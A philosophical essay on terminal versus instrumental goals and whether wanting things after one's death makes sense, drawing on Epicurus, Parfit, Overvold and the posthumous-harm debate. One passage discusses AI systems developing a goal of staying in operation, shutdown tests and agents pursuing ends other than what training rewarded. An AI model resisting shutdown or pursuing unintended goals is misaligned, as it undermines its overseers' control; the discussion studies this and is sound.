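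The evolutionary story can't establish the opposite conclusion either. A mother bear may risk her life to protect her cubs, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, calling this altruism in the broad sense doesn't imply that she acts for their sake.

Evolution gave people both concern for posterity and the enjoyment of warm feelings. Bob, the forum character who thought wanting children was a mistake, said his brain was full of biases, and he might dismiss concern for posterity as one of them because it evolved. But he treats warm feelings as worth having. If an evolved origin showed that a goal was only a means to something else, it would show this about his own goals too.

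### Stored values that have gone stale

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* suggests how a planner can keep pursuing a means after it stops serving its end. Yudkowsky calls the planner's shortcut a cached value, a programmer's term for a result stored for reuse. A planner who doesn't notice that the means no longer leads to the end will keep using the stored value instead of recalculating it.

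Suppose a grocer answers every complaint promptly because a good name brings in customers. After a few years he no longer thinks about the customers and just treats a complaint as worth answering, with a stored value of 6 against the 2 it costs him in time and trouble. Then he sells the shop and retires, and a former customer writes to complain about some old cheese. He might respond in one of three ways:

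- He calculates again. A good name now brings him nothing, so answering is worth 0 − 2 = −2, and he throws the letter away.
- He uses the stored value without noticing that it is out of date. Answering seems to be worth 6 − 2 = 4, so he writes back.
- He calculates again, but over the years he has come to value his good name at 3 for its own sake. Answering is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so he writes back.

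An observer can't tell the second grocer from the third by this letter, and looking for a bigger sacrifice wouldn't help. If answering cost 4, the second grocer would still do it and the third wouldn't, so the man with the stale value would look more devoted to his good name than the man who really cares about it. The difference appears when somebody reminds them that the shop has gone. The second grocer stops writing, while the third, who already knew, carries on.

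Yudkowsky thinks people seldom lose track of plans they made themselves, and that they go wrong mainly when they talk about goals in the abstract. For example, nobody opens car doors all day for fear of being stuck outside the car. But he also thinks we probably don't store the whole history of how we came by our values, and he calls attempts to recover it "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology". The second grocer may have forgotten that he ever answered letters for the sake of trade, so if someone asks him what he does it for, he may say "nothing further" and believe it.

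### A means, a habit or an end

The best time to check is therefore after the person learns that the further end is gone. A shopper who hasn't heard that the earthquake destroyed the chocolate will still drive to the shop to get it.

| | When the further end has gone | On reflection | Willing to give something up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live means | stops | sees no point in it now | no |
| Habit | continues for a time | sees no point in it and would be glad to stop | not knowingly |
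| New terminal goal | continues | still wants it | yes |

The middle column needs care because people can approve of a habit. Mill says that we may go on willing from habit what we no longer desire for itself. Sometimes this goes against our deliberate preference, as with a harmful indulgence. But the habit may also carry out a settled purpose, as when a person of confirmed virtue does the right thing without thinking of the pleasure in it. Mill thinks we should cultivate this second sort of habit because it makes people reliable, so he values it as a means. When someone endorses a habit, we should therefore ask what they endorse it for.

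People can also disown something they want for its own sake. A man may be ashamed of wanting his old rival to fail, and wish he didn't, but still want it. Someone who says "I wish I didn't care" has an unwelcome end, unlike someone who says "I don't care whether this happens, I just keep doing it", who has only a habit.

A sacrifice can also be misleading evidence that someone wants a thing for its own sake. Allport quotes an alcoholic in confinement whose craving returned every three weeks and made him physically ill. Such a man might give up almost anything for a drink, but want it mostly to end the craving. A sacrifice is better evidence when the person makes it calmly, knows what they are giving up, and would get no relief from it.

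### A good name after death

The wish for a good name after death is harder to classify because reputation is so useful to the living. It brings people work, credit, friends and the benefit of the doubt, and someone who has relied on it for sixty years may go on caring about it even when it can do nothing for him.

Suppose the retired grocer learns that a local historian is writing a book that will wrongly say he sold short weight during the war. The book will appear after the grocer's death. He could prevent the error by finding the old inspection records, but this would take a month and a good part of his savings.

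His concern may still be a means to something else he wants. Perhaps his daughter now has a shop under the family name, and the story would drive away her customers. If so, he wants a good name after his death for the sake of her trade, which will also continue after his death, so he still wants something posthumous for its own sake. We can test this by imagining that she sells the shop and moves abroad, where nobody will ever hear of the book. If he would then lose interest in the records, he only wanted to protect her.

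His concern may instead be a habit. He flushes when he hears about the book, just as he would at gossip in the street. Then he remembers that he will be dead and that his daughter is safely abroad, and decides that what the book says doesn't matter to him. He may still flush whenever he thinks of it, but he doesn't look for the records.

In the third case, he knows all this and looks for the records anyway. He can say that he has no further purpose in doing so, and he would rather have the error corrected without ever finding out than die falsely believing it had been. His wish came from a habit of protecting his name for the sake of trade, but he still wants the error corrected for its own sake now that the trade has gone.

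Even then, his terminal goal could be either to have a good name or to have the truth known. If he would be just as pleased for the book to praise him for something he hadn't done, he wants people to think well of him. If he would write to the historian to correct that too, he wants the truth known.

### Whether the distinction is confused

Some critics think there are no terminal goals. One of them, in a forum post, imagines sorting genes into "instrumental" genes, which help an organism reproduce, and "terminal" genes, which the organism exists to pass on. This would make some correct predictions. If we treated the genes for chlorophyll as terminal, we would expect a plant's other genes to evolve in ways that helped pass them on, and broadly they do. But plants don't exist to pass on chlorophyll genes. Those genes are hard to replace because they came early and many later ones depend on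 them.

The critic thinks that human values grow in a similar way. We start with a few values and develop strategies for achieving them, and these strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. On this view, we can say which goals have power over others and which are easiest to replace, and we don't need to add that some are terminal.

A goal may be hard to give up because so much else depends on it, and an observer can mistake it for a goal held for its own sake. If Scheffler's rivals are right that people want humanity to survive only because their projects need it, then humanity's survival is a goal of this kind.

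But the distinction describes the role a goal plays in a particular choice, not how deeply rooted the goal is. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of spinach, which a person, like Alice with her vegetables, may eat for her health or because she likes it. We can find out why she is eating it tonight without knowing how her tastes developed or whether they will be the same next year. The critic's own description also relies on something like this distinction, since a strategy *for* achieving a value is a means to it.

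A second critic objects to the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals because our values may form a network in which each refers to others and none is at the root. He imagines wanting both to marry his boyfriend and to make him happy. Marriage might make his boyfriend happy, but the critic would still have both goals if it made no difference or even made his boyfriend less happy. This is one of the easier cases for the distinction, because each want survives the loss of its link to the other, so he has two terminal goals that may conflict. An agent can have several terminal goals and weigh them against one another, as a maximizer might count each paperclip as worth two stamps.

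The same critic suspects that the goals he calls "terminal" are just instrumental goals he hasn't thought about enough. That is sometimes true, as with the second grocer, which is a reason to treat any verdict on whether a goal is terminal as provisional.

### Goals that don't fit either label

Some recent work describes goals that seem to fall between means and ends. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", something inside an organism that stands in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Such selectors have accumulated in layers, from taste and pain to feelings and social norms, and Heylighen says that no organism combines their outputs into a single utility. People also choose goals of their own, after something like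 a discussion among these parts of the mind.

From an evolutionary theorist's point of view, a dislike of bitterness is a means to fitness, but it isn't a means to anything for the animal, which knows nothing about fitness. The dislike falls between terminal and instrumental only if we confuse its evolutionary history with its present role. Heylighen's wording sometimes blurs this distinction, for example when he says that planning lets an organism choose a course of action that maximizes its fitness. People also plan for other ends, as when a couple uses contraception to avoid having children.

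He also argues that AI systems have no drive to survive or dominate, because nothing in the way people select and train them would produce one. How a system was selected and trained is evidence, but it can't establish what the system does now or why. To find that out, we need tests like the ones in which Google DeepMind let a model finish its task before shutting it down.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that AI systems are artefacts whose ends come from the people who design, train and use them, as a bed's purpose comes from its maker and not from the wood. Achieving such an end requires certain conditions, such as the system staying in operation. On this account, staying in operation follows from the end that people imposed, and is neither a separate end of the system's nor a malfunction. Fourie therefore thinks we should manage such goals instead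 of hoping to eliminate them. Similar behaviour can also arise by accident, he adds, when training, users' requests and the surroundings happen to combine to produce it, even though the imposed end doesn't require it.

The first kind is an ordinary means that still serves its end, and it should disappear when the end no longer needs it. The second is more like the rats' scratching and may persist. But an imposed end is also a fact about the makers, like the toaster designer's intention. Fourie himself mentions research on agents that competently pursue something other than what their training rewarded, and the makers' purpose is the wrong place to start with those agents.

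If the distinction describes a role in a choice, the critics are right that nobody needs a permanent list of terminal goals. A goal that is terminal for someone this year may be a means ten years later, or no longer a goal at all. The paperclip maximizer is unusual because it would never let nickel become an end, for the same reason that it wants its successor to want clips. One participant compared a person's goals to a growing organisation, whose founders hire staff to serve their aims and sometimes find that the staff have taken over. The maximizer can prevent this without giving anything up, but most people can't.

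The question may also have no answer yet. Until the grocer heard about the book, he may never have thought about his name after his death separately from its uses during his life. When someone asks whether he would still look for the records if his daughter's trade didn't depend on them, he may have to decide. His answer then shows what he wants from now on, but not necessarily what he wanted before.

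## Answer the objection that nothing matters to you once you are dead

The grocer who goes looking for the old inspection records has passed every test so far. A friend could still ask him, as people asked the forum poster, why he should care what the book says if he'll be dead when it comes out. She thinks his wish makes no sense, whether or not it serves some hidden further goal. She might think so because he won't be there to notice, because he is imagining that he will be, or because the correction can't do him any good.

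### Epicurus and the missing step

The oldest version of the complaint comes from Greece in about 300 BC. Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, tells his reader to get used to believing that "death is nothing to us". Good and evil require awareness, he says, and death takes all awareness away. While we exist, death hasn't come, and when it has come, we no longer exist. To reach the friend's conclusion, the argument would have to go like this:

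1. I won't experience anything after my death.
2. Only what I experience can be good or bad for me.
3. So nothing that happens after my death can be good or bad for me.
4. So I have no reason to care now about what happens then.

Epicurus argues for line 3 and uses it to cure the fear of death. Line 4 needs a further premise, that people have reason to care only about what is good or bad for themselves, which does not follow from anything about death. Epicurus comes close to this premise in the letter when he says that we do everything to be free from pain and fear, a form of psychological egoism. But anyone who accepts that view must also stop caring about living strangers for their own sake. If we reject it, we can accept lines 1 to 3 and still want the town's children to be well.

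Epicurus adds that whatever doesn't trouble us when it comes can cause only "a groundless pain in the expectation". This is good advice about fears for oneself. A man who dreads an operation because he expects to feel the knife should stop dreading it once the surgeon explains the anaesthetic. But suppose someone tells him that a gang will attack his daughter while he is unconscious, and that he will wake with no memory of the warning and never hear about the attack. The attack won't trouble him when it comes, but his horror is still well founded because it is about what will happen to her.

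Epicurus himself seems to have cared about what would happen after his death. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius preserves a will in which Epicurus provides for his school and for the children of his dead friend Metrodorus. Cicero, in *On Ends*, thought this inconsistent with Epicurus's philosophy. The will does conflict with the claim that people want only their own freedom from pain, unless Epicurus made it just for the good feeling it gave him. But it is consistent with lines 1 to 3, which are not about Metrodorus's children.

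The forum poster's reply, that the person who cares is the living one, is therefore a good answer to line 4. The caring has to happen during the person's life, but the event they care about does not. People find this easy to accept about the past. The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, argued in *On the Nature of Things* that the time after our deaths will be like the time before our births, when Carthage was at war with Rome and we felt nothing. He was right that we felt nothing, but a Roman of his day could still be glad that Carthage had lost more than a century earlier. If the two periods are alike, that is a reason to expect people to care about both. The practical difference is that people can affect only the future, as the retired builder can by paying for pipes.

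### The man who watches his own corpse

Lucretius has a better objection. He describes a man who claims to believe that he will feel nothing when he is dead, yet resents the thought that his body will rot or that wild animals will tear it apart. According to Lucretius, this man imagines another self standing beside the corpse and attributes his own feelings to the corpse. He forgets that after a real death no other self will be left to grieve for him.

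Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), finds the same mistake in our pity for the dead. We pity them for losing the sunlight, lying in a cold grave and fading from the memory of friends, though Smith points out that none of this affects their happiness. He explains that we imagine ourselves in their place, as if our living souls were lodged in their lifeless bodies. He thought that imagining death this way also makes us dread our own, which spoils our happiness but protects society by restraining people from injustice.

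Some posthumous wishes do depend on this illusion. A man may insist on a grave overlooking the sea because he pictures himself enjoying the view. He can test the wish by picturing the scene again without anyone who will be dead by then. He may then find that any grave would do. If he still wants the one by the sea because his widow likes walking there, his wish is about her and doesn't depend on the illusion.

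The builder's wish should survive too, because the scene she hopes for contains children and clean water but not herself. She may have to picture the children from some point of view, as if she were standing there, but that is part of how she imagines the scene, not part of what she wants. A photograph of an empty beach also has a point of view without having the photographer in it.

In *Why Care About the Future?*, the environmental philosopher Ernest Partridge (1981) supposes that astronomers have become virtually certain that the sun will explode in two hundred years and destroy all life, along with every trace of human culture. Nobody now living would be there, and neither would anyone they might come to love. Scheffler's asteroid would also kill your friends, but the two-hundred-year delay removes that complication. Partridge expects that most people would still find the prospect dreadful.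 It would be hard to blame the illusion for that reaction. Pointing out to someone that she won't be there for the explosion would be an odd way to comfort her, since she already knows that. However, this is only Partridge's guess about how people would react, and Bob might not care.

Partridge's explanation of the reaction could seem to introduce a second illusion. He proposes a "law of import transference": if something matters to a person, that person will also feel that it matters objectively and intrinsically. He compares this to George Santayana's theory of beauty, in which we mistake our pleasure in an object for one of the object's qualities. A sceptic could say that the builder likewise mistakes her attachment to the children's health for a fact about its importance.

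Suppose the sceptic persuades her that nothing is important unless it is important to someone. She can still want the children to be well, and want it for its own sake, just as a man who decides that beauty depends on the viewer may still rescue a painting from a fire. People can have a terminal goal without a theory about where its value comes from.

Partridge also quotes the philosopher John Passmore, who thinks it self-contradictory to say that you love a person, a place or an institution but don't care what happens to it after your death. This may be too strong for places. A woman can love a rented cottage for the summers she spends there and not mind if it falls into the sea after she dies. Passmore's claim is more convincing about people. A father who wants his daughter to have a good life wants her whole life to go well, and she will probably outlive him.

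Partridge contrasts misers with artists. In his view, misers value money in itself but want it to do well only for their own sake, so they probably think little about what happens to it after they die, except to wish they could keep it. Artists usually care very much about what happens to their paintings.

Partridge also claims that concern for things beyond oneself, which he calls self-transcendence, is a basic human need, and that people who lack it deserve pity. He tests this on the life of a playboy, and observes that even Hugh Hefner, the publisher of *Playboy*, set up a foundation and gave money to political causes. He then imagines a richer and more selfish man who cares only about his own satisfaction. He suspects that such a life would come to feel confined, but admits that this is only a suspicion. Trisel (2004) responds to the claim about a need by saying that it is understandable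 to want our children and friends to go on living, but he reasonably asks why it should matter to us whether remote generations, whom we will never know, are born at all.

"Because we need it to" wouldn't be a good answer to why the future matters to us, even if it were true, because it would treat the concern as a means to our own wellbeing. Partridge says that in acting for posterity's good we also act for our own, which seems to support the doubter on the forum. But the benefit comes from *having* the concern, as it does for the person who is cheered up by caring about the next century, and Partridge adds that the concern must genuinely focus on what future people need. Some people can also have the concern without everyone needing it, so Bob may lack it and still be in excellent health.

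### Wanting what can't do you any good

The grocer's friend might accept all this and still call his wish irrational, because a correction that appears after his death can't benefit him.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984, quoted in Heathwood's 2025 survey *Posthumous Harm*), Derek Parfit describes a case in which he meets a stranger who has what everyone believes is a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and later the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. Parfit finds it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better, but there was nothing irrational about his wanting it.

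Parfit is alive the whole time, so the difference between what people want and what is good for them doesn't depend on death. If he had died the day before the stranger recovered, his wish would have been the same and no less reasonable.

The philosopher Mark Overvold also distinguished what a person wants from what is good for them, by thinking about self-sacrifice. Suppose a doctor chooses to stay in a town with plague, knowing that staying will probably kill her, because all things considered she would rather stay. If what is good for a person were whatever they most want, staying would be best for the doctor and she would be sacrificing nothing. Nobody could ever knowingly and willingly sacrifice their own good. Since people plainly do, some of the things they want must fall outside their own good.

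Overvold therefore restricted which desires count towards a person's own good. As Heathwood explains his view, getting what you want is good for you in itself only when the event you want requires you to exist at the time it happens. Suppose the doctor's desire for her patients' recovery has a strength of 10 and her desire for her own survival has a strength of 6. She acts on the stronger desire and stays. But the patients could recover whether or not she existed, so only her desire to survive counts towards her own good, and her sacrifice in staying is 6.

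The same rule excludes everything that happens after a person's death, and Overvold accepts this. He found it hard to see how such events could contribute to anyone's self-interest. But there would be no need to stop posthumous wishes from counting towards a person's good if nobody had any. The forum doubter found it odd that anyone would want such things for their own sake, but Overvold took it for granted that people want them, even though he thought they could do a person no good.

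The friend could reply that the doctor is irrational too, because all our reasons come from our own good. Some philosophers have held this view, but it makes wanting a living stranger to recover irrational as well, so the grocer's death is irrelevant. Even if they are right, an irrational terminal goal is still a terminal goal, like that of the man who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays. If only conscious beings can be well or badly off, the paperclip maximizer may have no good of its own, but it would still choose the factory that makes the most clips after it no longer exists.

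### Whether anything can harm the dead

The botanist who bred the blight-resistant trees is a harder case because she wants her own work to succeed, which raises the question of whether its success after her death would do *her* any good. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether later events can harm the dead, not whether they can benefit them, but presumably either both are possible or neither is.

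The main argument that events after your death can matter to you starts with harms that living people don't feel. Heathwood takes an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are always polite to his face. Many people think this is a misfortune for him even if he never finds out. If so, something can be bad for a person without affecting their experience, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether the ridicule starts the day before he dies or the day after.

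The standard explanation of posthumous harm is that it is bad for people when something they want fails to happen. Heathwood imagines a man, Zed, who wants to be cremated. If his family bury him, they frustrate his desire, and on this account they harm him. David Boonin defends an account of this kind in *Dead Wrong* (2019). In *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (2024), Asker finds versions of the underlying principle in the work of Boonin, Steven Luper and Douglas Portmore.

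James Stacey Taylor denies that posthumous harm is possible. In a 2012 book, he defends hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad for us in themselves. Since the dead have no experiences, he concludes that nothing can harm them. His position is consistent, but it implies that the man with the treacherous friends is no worse off as long as he never suffers from what they do.

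Critics who aren't hedonists can still ask who suffers the harm, since Zed no longer exists when his family bury him. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg answered in the 1970s that the true victims are a person's interests, which can outlast the person. He later withdrew this answer because it made each interest sound like "a little person in its own right". In 1984 he and George Pitcher argued that the victim is the person as he was when alive. On this view, Zed suffered the harm while he was alive and wanted a cremation he wasn't going to get.

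Defenders reply that although this may sound as if the burial causes something in the past, it doesn't, so it doesn't break the rule that effects can't come before their causes. Heathwood gives the example of Mia, who announces that she is smoking the last cigarette of her life. If she smokes another five years later, she makes it true that the earlier cigarette wasn't her last, but she doesn't change anything that happened that day. Similarly, the burial determines whether Zed's desire was one that would come true, without changing what he felt or did. The botanist's trees are connected to her past in the same way.

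Taylor accepts that Mia's case is harmless but says defenders must show that *harming* can work like this. Heathwood thinks they can. If having a desire that won't come true is bad for someone at the time they have it, then the burial only has to make it true that Zed had such a desire. That seems right, but a hedonist will reject the condition and say that an unfulfilled desire isn't bad for anyone who doesn't notice.

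Others object to the account of harm itself. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* argues that Pitcher's definition of harm as thwarting someone's interests would make it impossible to grade students fairly or end a relationship without harming anyone. It also asks when a Mrs White was harmed if her business, the chief interest of her life, failed after she died. It would be absurd to say she was harmed when the business failed, because she didn't exist then.

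### When the harm would happen

Pitcher and Feinberg's answer, that the harm happens while the person has the desire, has a problem with desires that people lose. Richard Brandt's six-year-old son decided that he would like to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to at fifty, it seems no misfortune for him, at either age, if he doesn't ride one. But people who want something to happen after their death will likewise no longer have the desire when the time comes.

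Defenders can say that the boy wanted the ride only on condition that he would still want it, whereas nobody wants to be cremated only on condition that they will still want it when they are dead. The same difference separates the woman who wants to swim tomorrow if she still feels like it from Marian, who wants the wall to be blue regardless. The difference is real, but Heathwood doubts that it is enough. Even if the boy had wanted the ride whether or not he would still want it later, it seems implausible that missing it harms him.

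Another reply is that missing the ride does harm him, but the harm lies in the past, where he can ignore it. One of Parfit's cases makes this more plausible. A patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. He will hope he had the ten hours, although that is far more pain. If past harms matter so little, the man of fifty can forget the roller coaster. This is a problem for the defenders, though, because the harm to Zed is also in the past by the time his family are choosing a coffin, so perhaps they can ignore it too. Heathwood mentions some possible answers. Zed's relatives may have no reason to share a patient's preference for past pain over future pain, and the preference may be less rational for frustrated desires than for pain.

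A few philosophers say instead that the harm happens after death. In *Permanent Value*, Frugé (2022) suggests that people go on existing after they die as abstract objects, so their lives can still have value for them. This is a large assumption to make to explain a case like Zed's funeral. Heathwood asks how an abstract object could be well or badly off when it isn't conscious. In another paper, Frugé (2022) again argues that people can have wellbeing after death. According to Heathwood, he now thinks this doesn't require anyone to exist at the time, even as an abstract object.

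### Work that succeeds or fails afterwards

The botanist has a better claim than Zed to benefit after death, because her work took up so much of her life. According to Portmore's *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (2007), many philosophers hold that achieving your goals can add to your welfare apart from any good that comes from what you achieve or from the process of achieving it. On this view, saving the forests could be good for the botanist even if she had no use for forests and found plant breeding tedious.

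*Permanent Value* adapts an example from Jeff McMahan. A brilliant but very poor student puts herself through medical school by years of hardship. In one version she goes on to a successful career, and in the other she has a breakdown and fails. The hard years felt the same in both, but success seems to redeem them and failure to make them pointless. In McMahan's original case, the student dies.

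If a later event can redeem or spoil a stretch of someone's life, it isn't obvious that the event must happen before she dies. The botanist's forty years of work might turn out to have been worthwhile if her trees spread, or wasted if the blight adapts and kills them. This view also avoids the problem with Parfit's stranger, since he did nothing to bring about the cure. But as Luper notes, people usually don't think they have got what they wanted until it happens. The botanist wouldn't say on her deathbed that she had saved the forests, even if it later turned out that she had.

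Kultgen (2022) argues in *Posthumous Repugnancy* that if people can be harmed after death, a great many minor harms could make an exceptionally good life not worth living. Suppose a novelist's life is worth 1,000 to her, and each misprint in editions published after her death, which she would have hated, is worth −1. After 1,001 misprints, she would have been better off without her happy life. Someone defending the view that people can be harmed after death could limit how much later events count in total, but would need a reason for the limit other than wanting to avoid this result.

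People can also overestimate how much the value of their lives depends on what lasts. Bovens (2017), in *The Last Hope Part 1*, describes a friend, a retired doctor, who was proud only of a family tree he had compiled. When Bovens asked about his patients, the doctor said most of them were dead and nothing of that work would remain. Bovens thinks this is a mistake, because healing people did them good at the time. The botanist could say something similar if her trees failed, though her work would have helped fewer people.

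Heathwood ends his survey by saying how hard it is to know whether posthumous harm is real. The strongest argument for it seems to be the one about a life's work, and the weakest the one about any desire at all.

### Why the concern doesn't depend on the answer

The builder wants the children to be healthy, and she never supposed that their health would do her any good after she died. So even if everything in Taylor's book is right, she can accept it and leave her will as it is. The same is true of the grocer, if he wants the truth known, and of the forum poster who hoped that some kind of thinking being would continue to exist.

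Taylor's conclusion doesn't count against the botanist's wish either, if she wants to be the person who saved the forests and doesn't care whether that makes her better off. Her wish is partly about herself, but it needn't be a wish for her own good, just as a man can want to have been honest in a lawsuit that ruined him.

The wish for one's own good does depend on the debate. Suppose a general wants a statue because he believes that his life will be better for him if later generations admire him. If nothing after his death can be good for him, he wants something he can't have. He may still want it, but he has lost his reason to pay for the statue.

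The best argument against separating the concern from the person's own good begins with what it is to care about something. Harry Frankfurt wrote in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) that people who care about a thing are invested in it. They open themselves to loss when it suffers and to benefit when it flourishes. An opponent can build on this:

1. If you care about a thing for its own sake, your life goes better or worse as the thing does.
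2. Nothing that happens after your death can make your life go better or worse.
3. So you can't care, for its own sake, about how a thing does after your death.

The argument is valid, and it might explain why the forum poster's answer never worked. "I care now" can sound like a mere preference, when the other person is thinking of the kind of caring where you stand to lose something.

But suppose two mothers each have a son travelling abroad, and both sons fall dangerously ill on a Tuesday. One mother dies suddenly on the Monday before and the other on the Wednesday after, and neither hears about the illness. By this argument, the second mother could care how her son would be on Tuesday, but the first couldn't. Yet until the first mother died, both wanted the same thing, worried in the same way and sent the same parcels, and neither knew when she would die. Whether a mother cares about her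 son's health on Tuesday can't depend on a date of death she doesn't know. So at least one of the argument's premises is false.

Which line fails may vary from case to case. With a mother or a botanist, what happens after her death plausibly affects how well her own life went, but then a disaster after her death would plausibly be a misfortune for her, contrary to line 2. With Parfit's stranger, line 2 looks safe but line 1 looks doubtful, since Parfit wanted the cure and had nothing to gain from it. Hedonism doesn't save the argument. It supports line 2, but it also implies that the mother who was still alive on Tuesday lost nothing, because she never heard the news. The hedonist then has to give up line 1 or say that she didn't care either.

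Someone who thinks that fulfilling *any* desire benefits the person who has it will accept line 1 and reject line 2. The doubter might welcome this, since the builder would then gain from the children's health after all. But Butler's point about the stone applies again, since on that theory their health is good for her only because she already wants it.

An opponent could say that a want without any such investment doesn't count as caring. That may be true of the paperclip maximizer, but the builder is invested. She would be distraught, and would call her lawyer, if she learned today that her new pipes would start leaching lead into the water in fifty years.
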